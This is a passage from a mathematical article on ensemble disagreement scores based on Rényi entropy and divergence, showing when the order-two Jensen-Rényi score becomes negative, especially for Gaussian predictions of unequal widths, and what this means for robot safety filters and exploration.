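(1/(α−1)) ln Σ_y g(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α).

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outcomes, and let Q*(y) = g(y)/Z, which is a proper distribution. Replacing g with Z × Q* turns the expression into

(α/(α−1)) ln Z + D_α(Q*‖Q).

Only the last term depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

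I_α = (α/(α−1)) ln Σ_y [(1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y)^α]^(1/α).

At order one, three of the scores are equal. The Jensen-Rényi divergence becomes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the members' average Kullback-Leibler divergence to the mixture p̄. Sibson information becomes the minimum over Q of their average Kullback-Leibler divergence to Q. That average equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence plus D(p̄‖Q), so the minimum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, reached when Q is the mixture. Nielsen (2021), in *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances*, uses the same minimization with other distances and other kinds of average to build counterparts of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. At order one, the average pairwise divergence exceeds the Jensen-Shannon divergence by the average of D(p̄‖pₘ), the divergence from the mixture to each member.

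As the order moves away from one, the scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose nine members of an ensemble give heads a probability of one, and the tenth gives tails a probability of one. The mixture is 90/10, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.325 nats. Each member's prediction has zero entropy, so the Jensen-Rényi divergence equals the entropy of the mixture, which at order two is −ln(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.198. Sibson information at order two is 2 ln(√0.9 + √0.1) = 0.470. The average divergence to the mixture stays at 0.325 at every order, because each member's divergence is the negative log of the probability that the mixture gives to that member's predicted outcome. Raising the order therefore reduces the tenth member's effect on the Jensen-Rényi divergence and increases its effect on Sibson information. A researcher who chooses a high order to emphasise rare warnings would instead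 de-emphasise them with a Jensen-Rényi score.

### One certain model and one uniform model

Suppose one model is certain of outcome 1 and another spreads its probability evenly over n outcomes, including outcome 1. They clearly disagree, and more so as n grows. Their mixture gives outcome 1 a probability of ½(1 + 1/n) and each of the other n − 1 outcomes 1/(2n). Its sum of squares is

¼(1 + 1/n)² + (n − 1)/(4n²) = (n² + 3n)/(4n²) = ¼(1 + 3/n),

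so its order-two entropy is ln 4 − ln(1 + 3/n). The certain model has zero entropy and the uniform one has ln n, so their average is ½ ln n. The order-two Jensen-Rényi divergence is

JR₂ = ln 4 − ln(1 + 3/n) − ½ ln n.

With n = 9 outcomes, the mixture's entropy is ln 4 − ln(4/3) = ln 3, and the average entropy is ½ ln 9, which is also ln 3. The score is therefore zero even though the models disagree strongly. Setting the score to zero gives n − 4√n + 3 = 0, whose solutions are n = 1, where the models agree, and n = 9. The score is positive for 2 to 8 outcomes and negative for 10 or more, and it falls without limit as n grows. At n = 100 it is 1.386 − 0.030 − 2.303, or −0.946.

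At n = 9, the mixture gives outcome 1 a probability of 5/9. The certain model's Kullback-Leibler divergence to the mixture is ln(9/5) = 0.588, and the uniform model's is (1/9) ln(1/5) + (8/9) ln 2 = 0.437. Their average, 0.513, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. At n = 100 it is 0.665, close to the maximum of ln 2, or 0.693.

For order-two Sibson information, g(1) is √(½(1 + 1/n²)) and g(y) is 1/(n√2) for every other outcome. At n = 9 the values of g sum to 0.711 + 0.629 = 1.340, so the score is 2 ln 1.340 = 0.585. At n = 100 the sum is 1.407 and the score is 0.683.

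The table gives all four scores at n = 100.

| Score | Order 1/2 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 1.783 | 0.665 | −0.946 |
| Average pairwise divergence | 2.303 | infinite | infinite |
| Average divergence to the mixture | 0.602 | 0.665 | 0.683 |
| Sibson information | 0.598 | 0.665 | 0.683 |

The score ranks inputs incorrectly as well as having the wrong sign. With n = 3 the order-two Jensen-Rényi divergence is 0.144, much higher than at n = 100, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.318, less than half its value at n = 100. A learner that chose inputs with the highest order-two scores would pick the n = 3 case, where the models disagree less. *Cryptography in the Bounded-Quantum-Storage Model* (2007) uses the same pair of distributions, over strings of bits, to show that Rényi entropy above order one need not be concave.

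This happens because order-two entropy depends heavily on the most likely outcome. The certain model alone gives outcome 1 a probability of at least ½ in the mixture, so the mixture's sum of squared probabilities is at least ¼ and its order-two entropy is at most ln 4, however unsure the other model is. The uniform model's entropy is ln n, which grows without limit, and half of it enters the average. For large enough n, the average therefore exceeds the mixture's entropy.

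### Concavity and the critical order

The Jensen-Rényi divergence is non-negative for every ensemble exactly when Rényi entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture's entropy is never below its members' average entropy. The convexity of Rényi divergence guarantees this up to order one. Below order one, there is also a short direct proof. The power x^α is concave, so the mixture's Σ p̄(y)^α is at least the members' average value of that sum. The logarithm is also concave, so the log of that average is at least the average of the logs. Dividing by 1 − α, which is positive, preserves both inequalities, so JR_α is at least zero. *The world according to Renyi* attributes the entropy's concavity at these orders to the same two facts.

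Above order one, the two steps have opposite effects. The power is now convex and 1 − α is negative, so the first step still raises the mixture's entropy relative to the members' average. The logarithm is still concave, but dividing by a negative number reverses its effect, so the second step lowers the mixture's entropy relative to that average. The sign of the score depends on which effect is larger.

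Ben-Bassat and Raviv (1978), in *Renyi's entropy and the probability of error*, characterised where Rényi entropy is concave. Ho and Verdú, who credit them with the concavity proof, report that it is strictly concave for orders up to one and, in general, neither convex nor concave for higher orders. For orders up to one, the score is therefore zero only when the members agree.

Some orders above one are still safe if there are few outcomes. Zozor, Bosyk and Portesi (2013), in *General entropy-like uncertainty relations in finite dimensions*, note that Rényi entropy stays concave up to a critical order greater than one, which depends on the number of outcomes. *A Topos Theoretic Notion of Entropy* (2020) likewise notes that concavity fails above such an order. Neither gives a formula, but the curvature of the entropy supplies one. Move a prediction p slightly in a direction v whose entries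 sum to zero. The entropy curves downward if

(α − 1) × Σ p^α × Σ p^(α−2) v² ≥ α × (Σ p^(α−1) v)².

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the worst direction makes the squared sum on the right equal to Σ p^(α−2) v² multiplied by Σ p^α − 1/Σ p^(2−α). Substituting this and simplifying leaves a condition on p alone:

Σ p^α × Σ p^(2−α) ≤ α.

Rényi entropy of an order above one is concave exactly when this holds for every prediction over the n outcomes. For orders between one and two, the left-hand side is largest when one outcome has most of the probability and the others share the rest equally. Solving for the order at which the condition first fails gives the critical values:

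| Number of outcomes | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical order | 2 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.08 |

At order two the condition reduces to n × Σ p² ≤ 2. It always holds for binary predictions but fails for a confident prediction over three or more outcomes, so an order-two Jensen-Rényi score is guaranteed to be nonnegative only for binary predictions. With three outcomes, if one model is certain of the first outcome and another predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the score is −0.003. The score can be negative even when the predictions are nearly identical. For example, (0.91, 0.045, 0.045) and (0.89, 0.055, 0.055) give about −0.00003. For nearly identical predictions, changing the order only rescales the Rényi divergence, but it can change the sign of the Jensen-Rényi divergence.

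The critical order, above which the disagreement score can be negative, falls towards one as the number of outcomes grows. Continuous outcomes behave like the limit as that number grows, so no order above one guarantees a nonnegative score for them, even when the predictions are Gaussian.

A weaker guarantee holds at every order. *Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (2025) states that Rényi entropy is always quasi-concave, so the mixture's entropy is never below that of its least uncertain member. In the example with 100 outcomes, the mixture's 1.357 nats lies between the members' 0 and 4.605. A negative score therefore means that the mixture is less spread out than its members are on average, but still at least as spread out as the least uncertain one.

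### Dropping the logarithm

The concavity problem at order two comes from the logarithm, and without it the disagreement score cannot be negative. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) describe the general rule in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. Every strictly proper loss, the kind developers use to train probabilistic models, defines its own entropy, which is the lowest expected loss available. The entropy of the mixture then equals the members' average entropy plus their average Bregman divergence to the mixture, a measure of distance that comes with the loss and is never negative. Such an entropy is always concave, so no proper loss can produce a Rényi entropy above its critical order.

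The Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, is a proper loss, and its entropy is 1 − Σ p². Apart from a change of scale, this is the order-two Rényi entropy without the logarithm. It is also one of the Tsallis entropies, which Zozor and colleagues note are concave at every order. For the certain and uniform models at n = 100, the mixture's entropy is 0.7425 and the members' average is 0.495. The difference, 0.2475, is also the members' average squared distance from the mixture. For any n, this difference is ¼(1 − 1/n), which rises as the uniform model spreads out. A drawback is that Tsallis entropies of independent events do not add up.

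### The ceiling and the effect of merging outcomes

The Jensen-Rényi divergence has a second weakness below order one. Two models that are certain of different answers score ln 2, or 0.693, at every order. At order 1/2, a certain model and a uniform one score 1.783 when n = 100, much more than the two models that contradict each other, and this score grows without limit as n increases. From order one upwards, the score cannot exceed ln M. This is because raising a sum to a power above one gives at least as much as raising each part separately and adding the results, which limits how far the mixture's entropy can exceed the members' average.

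Merging outcomes can also raise the score. *A family of generalized quantum entropies* (Bosyk, Zozor and colleagues, 2015) shows that merging never raises an entropy in a broad family that includes Rényi's. But the Jensen-Rényi divergence is the mixture's entropy minus the members' average entropy, and merging can lower the average more than it lowers the mixture's entropy. In the example with 100 outcomes, merging everything except outcome 1 lowers the mixture's order-two entropy from 1.357 to 0.693 and the members' average from 2.303 to 0.010. The score rises from −0.946 to 0.683, although the merged predictions contain less information about how the models differ.

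The same thing can happen below order one. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over 100 outcomes, and another gives half its probability to an extra outcome and spreads the other half evenly over those 100. Their Jensen-Rényi score at order 1/2 is 0.076, but treating the 100 outcomes as one category raises it to 0.277. Order one is the only order that guarantees a classifier's score won't depend on how finely its classes are divided when the division is irrelevant to the disagreement.

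### Scores built from divergences

The other three scores are based on Rényi divergences, which at all orders above zero pass every test except the ceiling. The pairwise score averages these divergences, so it also fails only the ceiling test. At orders of one and above, it is infinite whenever one member gives zero probability to an outcome that another gives positive probability.

Neural classifiers rarely give a probability of exactly zero, but the problem remains in a milder form. Suppose one model gives heads and tails equal probability and another gives tails a probability of one in a million. Their average pairwise divergence at order one is 1.727 nats. If the second model instead gives tails a probability of one in a billion, this score rises to 2.590 nats. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.216 nats in both cases. The pairwise score therefore depends heavily on tiny probabilities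 that the training data barely constrain.

There is still an argument for the pairwise score. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) treat every score as an approximation of the divergence between the predicting model and the unknown true one. A score that uses the mixture assumes that the mixture is a fair approximation of the true model. But the mixture can make a prediction that no candidate model would make, such as 50/50 when half the members are certain of heads and the other half are certain of tails. The pairwise score instead treats each member as a possible true model and compares the others with it. Schweighofer and colleagues also point out that, at order one, only comparisons with the mixture guarantee a finite result, and that the mixture often works well in practice for flexible models such as neural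 networks.

The average divergence to the mixture passes all four tests at every order above zero, because each member's divergence from the mixture is at most ln M. Merging outcomes before or after averaging the members gives the same mixture, so the data processing inequality applies to each term.

Sibson information passes them too. It is the minimum of a divergence over distributions Q, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if a single Q matches every member. Merging outcomes never raises the divergence for any Q, so it never raises the minimum. Ho and Verdú prove that Sibson information is at most the order-1/α Rényi entropy of the model weights, which is ln M when the weights are equal. They also show that Sibson information never falls as the order rises, and derive its limits at the extreme orders.

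At order infinity the score is ln Σ_y maxₘ pₘ(y). Someone who sees one outcome and must guess which of the M members produced it does best to choose the member that gave it the highest probability. This guess is right with probability (1/M) Σ_y maxₘ pₘ(y), and a random guess is right with probability 1/M. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. For the certain and uniform models at n = 100, the best guess is right 99.5% of the time and the score is ln 1.99, or 0.688. At order zero the score is zero whenever some outcome has positive probability under every member, which makes it useless for most neural classifiers.

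| Score | Never negative | Zero only if members agree | At most ln M | Merging never raises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi | up to the critical order | up to the critical order | from order one upwards | order one only |
| Average pairwise | every order | every order | no | every order |
| Average to the mixture | every order | every order | every order | every order |
| Sibson information | every order | every order | every order | every order |

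In the table, "every order" means every order above zero. The scores that pass every test do not provide the simple split of total uncertainty into two parts. For the certain and uniform models at n = 100, the mixture's order-two entropy is 1.357 nats and Sibson information is 0.683. The difference, 0.674, is far below the members' average entropy of 2.303, so it cannot serve as the aleatoric part in the usual sense. The Jensen-Rényi divergence keeps the split by construction, and it has an exact formula at order two when the members output Gaussians.

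## Formulas for Gaussian predictions

The Jensen-Rényi divergence is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the members. When the members output Gaussians, each member's entropy has a short formula at every order. The mixture's entropy has a short formula at order two, which is the main reason researchers working with continuous outcomes choose that order.

### A single Gaussian

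In one dimension, a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² has density exp(−(y−μ)²/(2σ²))/√(2πσ²). Raising it to the power α multiplies the exponent by α. The result has the shape of a Gaussian with variance σ²/α, which is narrower than the original at orders above one and wider at orders below one. The area under that curve is known, so

∫ p(y)^α dy = (2πσ²)^(−α/2) × √(2πσ²/α).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by 1 − α gives ½ ln(2πσ²) + ln α/(2(α−1)). In *d* dimensions a covariance matrix Σ replaces the variance. It lists the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Nielsen and Nock (2011), in *On Rényi and Tsallis entropies and divergences for exponential families*, give the general result:

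H_α = ½ ln det Σ + (d/2) × (ln 2π + ln α/(α−1)).

In the entropy formula, only det Σ depends on the prediction, and the rest is a constant set by the order and the dimension. When the coordinates are independent, det Σ is the product of their variances. For the robot arm with σ = 0.1 metres, the entropy is −0.690 nats at order 1/2, −0.884 at order one and −1.037 at order two. Changing the order changes the entropy of every one-dimensional Gaussian by the same amount, so it cannot change which of two Gaussian predictions of the same dimension counts as more uncertain. The same is true within any family whose members differ only by a shift and a stretch.

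Mixtures of Gaussians also differ in shape, so the order matters for them. Suppose two members predict the same mean, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 10. Their mixture is a tall spike on a broad base. Its Shannon entropy is 2.060 nats, above the 1.419 of a single Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The ranking reverses at order two, where the mixture has 0.312 nats and the single Gaussian has 1.266. This is because the spike contributes most of the integral of the squared density, much as the most likely outcome does to the sum of squares for a categorical prediction.

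### Why the Shannon entropy of a mixture has no formula

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic in y, so its average depends only on the mean and the variance. For a mixture, the density is a sum of exponentials, and the average of its logarithm doesn't simplify in this way. Nielsen and Sun, in *Guaranteed Bounds on Information-Theoretic Measures of Univariate Mixtures*, note that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between mixtures provably has no closed formula. Nielsen (2019) points out that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between Gaussians also lacks one.

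The usual alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws random outcomes and averages the logarithm over them. According to *Closed-Form Information-Theoretic Divergences for Statistical Mixtures* (Nielsen, 2012), a close estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two mixtures takes a million to a billion samples.

An ensemble's Jensen-Shannon divergence is easy to estimate by sampling. A program can repeatedly pick a member m at random, draw an outcome y from its prediction, and average the values of ln(pₘ(y)/p̄(y)). No value exceeds ln M, where M is the number of members. Large negative values are rare because p̄(y)/pₘ(y) has an expected value of one, so the chance of a value below −t is at most e^(−t). With five members, these two limits keep the standard error from 10,000 draws to about 0.02 nats or less in any dimension.

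That is accurate enough for a single input, but a robot that scores thousands of candidate actions at every step would need tens of millions of draws each time. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a system that overrides a robot's actions when its learned model's predictions of their consequences are too uncertain. They rejected sampling as impractical in real time.

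### The order-two formula

At order two there is no logarithm inside the integral, and squaring the mixture gives a double sum over its members:

∫ p̄(y)² dy = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∫ pᵢ(y) pⱼ(y) dy.

Each integral on the right measures how much two members overlap. Its value follows from a fact about random draws. Draw one outcome from member i and another, independently, from member j. The difference between the two draws is Gaussian, with mean μᵢ − μⱼ and covariance Σᵢ + Σⱼ. The integral ∫ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y) dy adds up all the ways in which the two draws can coincide, so it is the density of their difference at zero. Writing N(x; μ, Σ) for the density at x of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the overlap is

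Oᵢⱼ = N(μᵢ; μⱼ, Σᵢ + Σⱼ) = exp(−½ Δᵀ(Σᵢ + Σⱼ)⁻¹Δ) / √((2π)^d det(Σᵢ + Σⱼ)),

where Δ = μᵢ − μⱼ. The order-two entropy of the mixture is then exact:

H₂(p̄) = −ln[(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ].

If the mixture's components have unequal weights, the product of the two weights replaces 1/M². *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for a small network that predicts a mixture of up to ten Gaussians over the possible meanings of a language model's answer. The paper uses order-two Rényi entropy instead of Shannon entropy because the formula requires no sampling when the system is in use.

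The same expansion works at any whole-number order above one, because a product of several Gaussian densities is still a multiple of a Gaussian density. Order two needs the fewest terms, and the number grows quickly with the order. A mixture with five members has 25 pairs at order two and 125 triples at order three. At fractional orders, such as 1/2, the power of a sum doesn't expand into finitely many products, so mixtures have no such formula.

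Nielsen's 2012 paper derives the corresponding overlaps for several families besides Gaussians, including Laplace distributions centred on zero and Wishart distributions, which statisticians use for random covariance matrices.

The formula is exact for order-two entropy, but not for Shannon entropy. Rényi entropy never increases with order, so H₂(p̄) is a lower bound on the Shannon entropy of the mixture. In the example of the spike on a broad base, this bound is 1.75 nats below the Shannon entropy. The order-two disagreement score is a difference between two order-two entropies, and it can be larger or smaller than the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

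### The Jensen-Rényi divergence of Gaussian members

The order-two entropy of a single member is −ln Oᵢᵢ, where Oᵢᵢ is the member's overlap with itself. Subtracting the average of these entropies from the entropy of the mixture gives

JR₂ = −ln[(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ] + (1/M) Σᵢ ln Oᵢᵢ.

Machine learning researchers usually credit this formula to Wang, Syeda-Mahmood and colleagues (2009). Their paper, *Closed-Form Jensen-Renyi Divergence for Mixture of Gaussians*, was about aligning several sets of points, such as points on the surfaces of different patients' hearts. They represented each set as a mixture of Gaussians and looked for the deformation that brought the mixtures closest together. Their version lets the mixtures differ in variance and number of components, because an average of Gaussian mixtures is itself a Gaussian mixture. It therefore also covers ensembles whose members each predict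 a mixture, such as five members with ten Gaussians each, which average to a mixture of 50.

*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) applied the formula to ensembles that predict how an environment will respond to an action. In its method, MAX, an agent plans actions to reach situations where its models disagree. MAX leaves the factor (2π)^(d/2) out of every overlap and subtracts a constant of (d/2) ln 2, while Seo and colleagues use self-overlaps, as above, and need no constant. The two versions give the same score. Omitting the constant from the MAX version would not change how inputs are ranked, but in 32 dimensions it would make every score 11.09 nats too high, which matters if the system compares the score with a fixed threshold.

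The formula requires M² overlaps, of which M(M+1)/2 are distinct because Oᵢⱼ = Oⱼᵢ, giving 15 for five members and 55 for ten. If each member treats the coordinates as independent, the computation needed for each overlap grows in proportion to the dimension. Seo and colleagues used ten members for a simulated car and five for a robot arm, and could predict the next state and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer.

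In high dimensions the overlaps themselves can become too small for a computer to store. With unit variances, a member's overlap with itself is (4π)^(−d/2). That is about 10⁻¹⁸ in 32 dimensions and 10⁻⁵⁵ in 100, far below the smallest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The program would round every overlap to zero and then try to take the logarithm of zero. Very confident predictions cause the opposite problem, because with a standard deviation of 0.01 in 100 dimensions the self-overlap is about 10¹⁴⁵, which is too large. Working with logarithms avoids both. The program computes each ℓᵢⱼ = ln Oᵢⱼ directly, finds the largest, L, and uses

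ln Σᵢ Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ = L + ln Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(ℓᵢⱼ − L).

At least one term in the last sum is exactly one, so the sum cannot vanish, and none of its terms exceeds one.

### Two models moving apart

Suppose two models predict a single number, each with variance 1, and their means are δ apart. Each model's overlap with itself is 1/√(4π), and their overlap with each other is smaller by a factor of exp(−δ²/4). The common factor 1/√(4π) cancels, which leaves

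JR₂ = −ln[½(1 + exp(−δ²/4))].

| Distance between the means, δ | Jensen-Rényi, order two | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.337 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 0.633 |
| very large | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In this example, the order-two score and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are both approximately δ²/8 for small δ and level off at ln 2 for large δ. They give the same ranking, but the order-two score needs no sampling.

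Neither score can exceed ln M for M members. At order two, Gaussian members that are far apart reach this maximum only if their self-overlaps are equal. Otherwise the score levels off at ln M plus the average logarithm of the self-overlaps minus the logarithm of their average. If the members have very different widths, the score can be negative.

With many dimensions, the scores can nearly reach their ceiling even when the members' predictions look similar in each dimension. If two unit-variance models differ by δ = 1 in each of 32 dimensions, the squared distance between their means is 32. The order-two score is then −ln[½(1 + e⁻⁸)], or 0.6928, against a ceiling of 0.6931, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.687. In any single dimension the two predictions overlap heavily, and the order-two score would be only 0.117. Together, the 32 differences are enough to tell from one outcome which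 model produced it, so neither score can rise much further.

This is a reasonable property for an information measure, since the outcome cannot reveal more than which of the two models is right, but it is awkward for an agent that uses the score as a reward. Once the members are far apart, moving them further apart barely changes the score, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer regions where its models disagree even more. In one dimension with unit variances, the order-two score at δ = 10 differs from its limit by about 10⁻¹¹.

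Shyam and colleagues include an adjustment that can keep the score below the ceiling, although they introduced it to control how sensitive the score is to the predicted variances. They replace each variance with a weighted average of itself and a fixed upper bound, and in all their continuous environments they gave the model's own variance a weight of only 0.1. For example, if the upper bound is 1 and two models each predict a variance of 0.01, with means 1 apart, the unadjusted score is at the ceiling. The adjustment raises each variance to 0.901 and lowers the score to 0.129. However, the score now depends mostly on the distance between the means in units of the chosen bound, and much less on the predicted variances.

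### Rényi divergence between two Gaussians

An ensemble score can also be built from the Rényi divergences between pairs of members, and these have an exact formula at every order. For Gaussians with means μ₀ and μ₁ and covariances Σ₀ and Σ₁, let Σ_α = (1−α)Σ₀ + αΣ₁ and Δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Then the divergence of the first from the second is

D_α = (α/2) Δᵀ Σ_α⁻¹ Δ − (1/(2(α−1))) ln[det Σ_α / ((det Σ₀)^(1−α) (det Σ₁)^α)].

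*Rényi Divergence Measures for Commonly Used Univariate Continuous Distributions* (Gil, Alajaji and Linder, 2013) lists this formula alongside formulas for nineteen families of one-dimensional distributions. If the covariances are equal, the second term is zero and the divergence is (α/2)ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, so the order α only rescales it. The divergence grows without limit as the means move apart. For the two models that differ by 1 in each of 32 dimensions, it is 16 nats at order one and 32 at order two.

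If the covariances differ, the formula holds only when Σ_α is positive definite, meaning that it gives a positive variance in every direction. Otherwise the divergence is infinite. For example, in one dimension at order two, the divergence depends on the integral of p₀(y)²/p₁(y). The numerator shrinks like exp(−y²/σ₀²), while 1/p₁(y) grows like exp(y²/(2σ₁²)). The integral is finite only if the numerator shrinks faster than 1/p₁(y) grows, which requires σ₀² < 2σ₁².

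Suppose the means are equal and σ₁² = 1. The table shows how the order-two divergence behaves as the first Gaussian widens.

| Variance of the first Gaussian, σ₀² | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Order-two divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.129 | 0.830 |
| 1.99 | 0.151 | 1.959 |
| 2 | 0.153 | infinite |

The predictions do not change much between the first row and the last, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence barely changes. In the other direction, from the narrower Gaussian to one with twice its variance, the order-two divergence is only 0.144. But a pairwise score averages both directions, so one infinite value makes the whole score infinite.

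In general, the divergence is finite only if the variance of the first Gaussian is less than α/(α−1) times that of the second. This limit is 11 times at order 1.1, three times at order 1.5 and two times at order two, and it approaches one as the order rises. In several dimensions, the condition must hold in every direction. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence adds up over independent dimensions, so two predictions that agree perfectly in 31 dimensions can still have an infinite divergence if their variances differ by a factor of two in the last. If each of 32 independent dimensions had a 5% chance of violating the condition, the chance of at least one violation would be 81%.

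Code that evaluates the formula without checking the condition can return a plausible but wrong answer. For example, if two independent dimensions each have σ₀² = 2.1 and σ₁² = 1, both diagonal entries of Σ₂ are −0.1. Its determinant is then +0.01, and the formula gives 1.56 nats, although the true value is infinite.

For orders below one, (1−α)Σ₀ + αΣ₁ is an average of two covariances with positive weights, so the condition always holds. For variances of 2 and 1 with equal means, the order-1/2 divergence is 0.059. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between Gaussians is also always finite, so a pairwise score of order one or below is finite whenever the members are Gaussian. Some estimators of a mixture's Shannon entropy use pairwise divergences of this kind.

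## Where the Gaussian disagreement score goes wrong

For Gaussian members, the order-two Jensen-Rényi divergence can be computed exactly with little computation, but it can be zero or negative even when the members clearly disagree. The same problem occurs when certain and uniform categorical models are combined, because order-two Rényi entropy is not concave. With Gaussians, the problem comes from members that predict different widths, and in many dimensions a small difference in width is enough.

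### Two Gaussians of different widths

Take two members that each predict d independent coordinates. In coordinate i, let the ratio of their standard deviations be e^(tᵢ). Write A and B for the members' self-overlaps and C for their overlap with each other. With two members the general formula becomes

JR₂ = ln 4 − ln[(A + B + 2C)/√(AB)].

A self-overlap is inversely proportional to the product of the member's standard deviations, so (A + B)/√(AB) is e^(½Σtᵢ) + e^(−½Σtᵢ), or 2 cosh(½Σtᵢ). The hyperbolic cosine, cosh x = (e^x + e^(−x))/2, equals 1 at x = 0 and grows in both directions. Each coordinate contributes a factor of √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) to C/√(AB). That factor equals 1/√cosh(tᵢ), which is (sech tᵢ)^½. A difference Δᵢ between the means multiplies C by a further factor, E = exp(−½ Σ Δᵢ²/(σ₁ᵢ² + σ₂ᵢ²)), which lies between 0 and 1. The result is

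JR₂ = ln 2 − ln[cosh(½Σtᵢ) + E × Π(sech tᵢ)^½].

The score is negative whenever the bracket exceeds 2.

When the means are equal, E = 1. In one dimension, the score then peaks at only 0.036, when one standard deviation is 3.2 times the other. It returns to zero at a ratio of 6.04 and is negative beyond that. In two or more dimensions with the same ratio in each, the score is negative for every ratio other than 1. For t ≠ 0, let x = (cosh t)^(d/2), which is above 1. The second term in the bracket is 1/x, and the first, cosh(dt/2), is at least x when d is 2 or more. The bracket is at least x + 1/x, which exceeds 2, so the score is negative.

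The table gives the scores when one member's standard deviation is twice the other's in every dimension. The Jensen-Shannon values come from numerical integration.

| Dimensions | Jensen-Rényi, order two | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.093 |
| 2 | −0.025 | 0.173 |
| 10 | −2.101 | 0.524 |

Extra dimensions make the members easier to tell apart, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises towards ln 2. The order-two score falls without limit.

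The problem comes from the sum Σtᵢ, which measures how much more confident one member is than the other across all coordinates. The cosh term lowers the score whenever this sum is not zero. If one member is twice as wide as the other in the first of two coordinates and half as wide in the second, the sum is zero and the score is 0.105.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows that, unlike the Gaussian disagreement score, a score built from a proper loss function never falls when the predictions spread out around the same average.

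### Members that do not overlap at all

One might hope that the problem is confined to members that agree about the mean and quarrel only about the noise. It isn't. Moving the means apart shrinks E and raises the score, but only up to a limit. When the predictions no longer overlap, E is zero and

JR₂ = ln 4 − ln(√r + 1/√r),

where r = e^(Σtᵢ) is the ratio of the square roots of the two covariance determinants, or equivalently of the products of the standard deviations. The score is zero when √r + 1/√r = 4, which gives √r = 2 + √3 and r = 13.9. The two models then contradict each other completely, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2, and the order-two score is the same as for two identical models. If r is any larger, the score is negative however far apart the means are.

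A ratio of 13.9 sounds extreme, but r is a product over dimensions.

| Dimensions | Ratio of standard deviations, in every dimension, that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 1.086 |
| 1,024 | 1.0026 |

The last two rows match real systems. Seo and colleagues trained robot models that compress camera images into a numerical description called the latent state. The random component of that state had 32 dimensions for a simulated car and 1,024 for robot-arm tasks.

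The table assumes that the same member is wider in every coordinate. If the differences in width have random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical size of Σtᵢ grows with the square root of the dimension. In 1,024 dimensions, random differences of about 8% per coordinate would make the score negative for roughly a third of non-overlapping pairs. In 32 dimensions, the differences would need to be about 50 to 60%.

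In larger ensembles, the members' widths can differ more before the score reaches zero. Suppose five members predict ten coordinates and their predictions don't overlap. If four have equal widths, the score reaches zero when the fifth is narrower by a factor of 1.48 in each coordinate, or wider by a factor of 2.5.

Disagreement about widths is likely to occur where it does the most harm. No training data constrain the predicted variance on unfamiliar inputs. Even on familiar ones, Gillis and Trappenberg describe training the variance output as delicate, because the usual Gaussian loss reduces the influence of examples with high predicted variance, so regions that the model fits poorly get too little weight.

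### What users of the score do about it

Some papers describe no correction for negative scores. Seo and colleagues treat a predicted transition as unfamiliar only if its score exceeds a threshold, so a transition with a negative score would count as familiar. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025), which tunes the safety constraints of a robot controller, also describes no correction. It keeps a candidate setting for further checks only when the ensemble's order-two score is below a threshold, so a setting with a negative score would be kept.

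Careful calibration of the threshold does not help. Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from held-out familiar data so that familiar inputs stay under it with a chosen probability. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about unfamiliar inputs, and no positive threshold can catch a negative score.

MAX's rescaling is a partial remedy. It gives each predicted variance a weight of 0.1 and a fixed upper bound a weight of 0.9. Shyam and colleagues introduced it for a different reason, because they worried that an agent would waste effort matching tiny predicted variances in a nearly deterministic environment, but that ignoring variance altogether would hurt exploration in a noisy one.

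Every rescaled variance lies between 0.9 and 1 times the bound, so two members' variances can differ by a factor of at most 10/9, and their standard deviations by at most 5.4%. If two members do not overlap and there are fewer than 50 dimensions, this keeps the score above zero, whatever variances the networks predict.

When the means coincide, the score can still be negative, but only slightly. In the worst case, one member's variance is at the bound in every coordinate and the other's is close to zero, which gives a rescaled score of −0.014 in ten dimensions and −0.163 in 32. An agent that seeks high scores would prefer places where its models agree to places where they disagree only about the noise.

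The rescaling also hides real disagreement between confident models. With a bound of 1, two models that each predict a standard deviation of 0.01 and whose means are 0.1 apart score only 0.0014.

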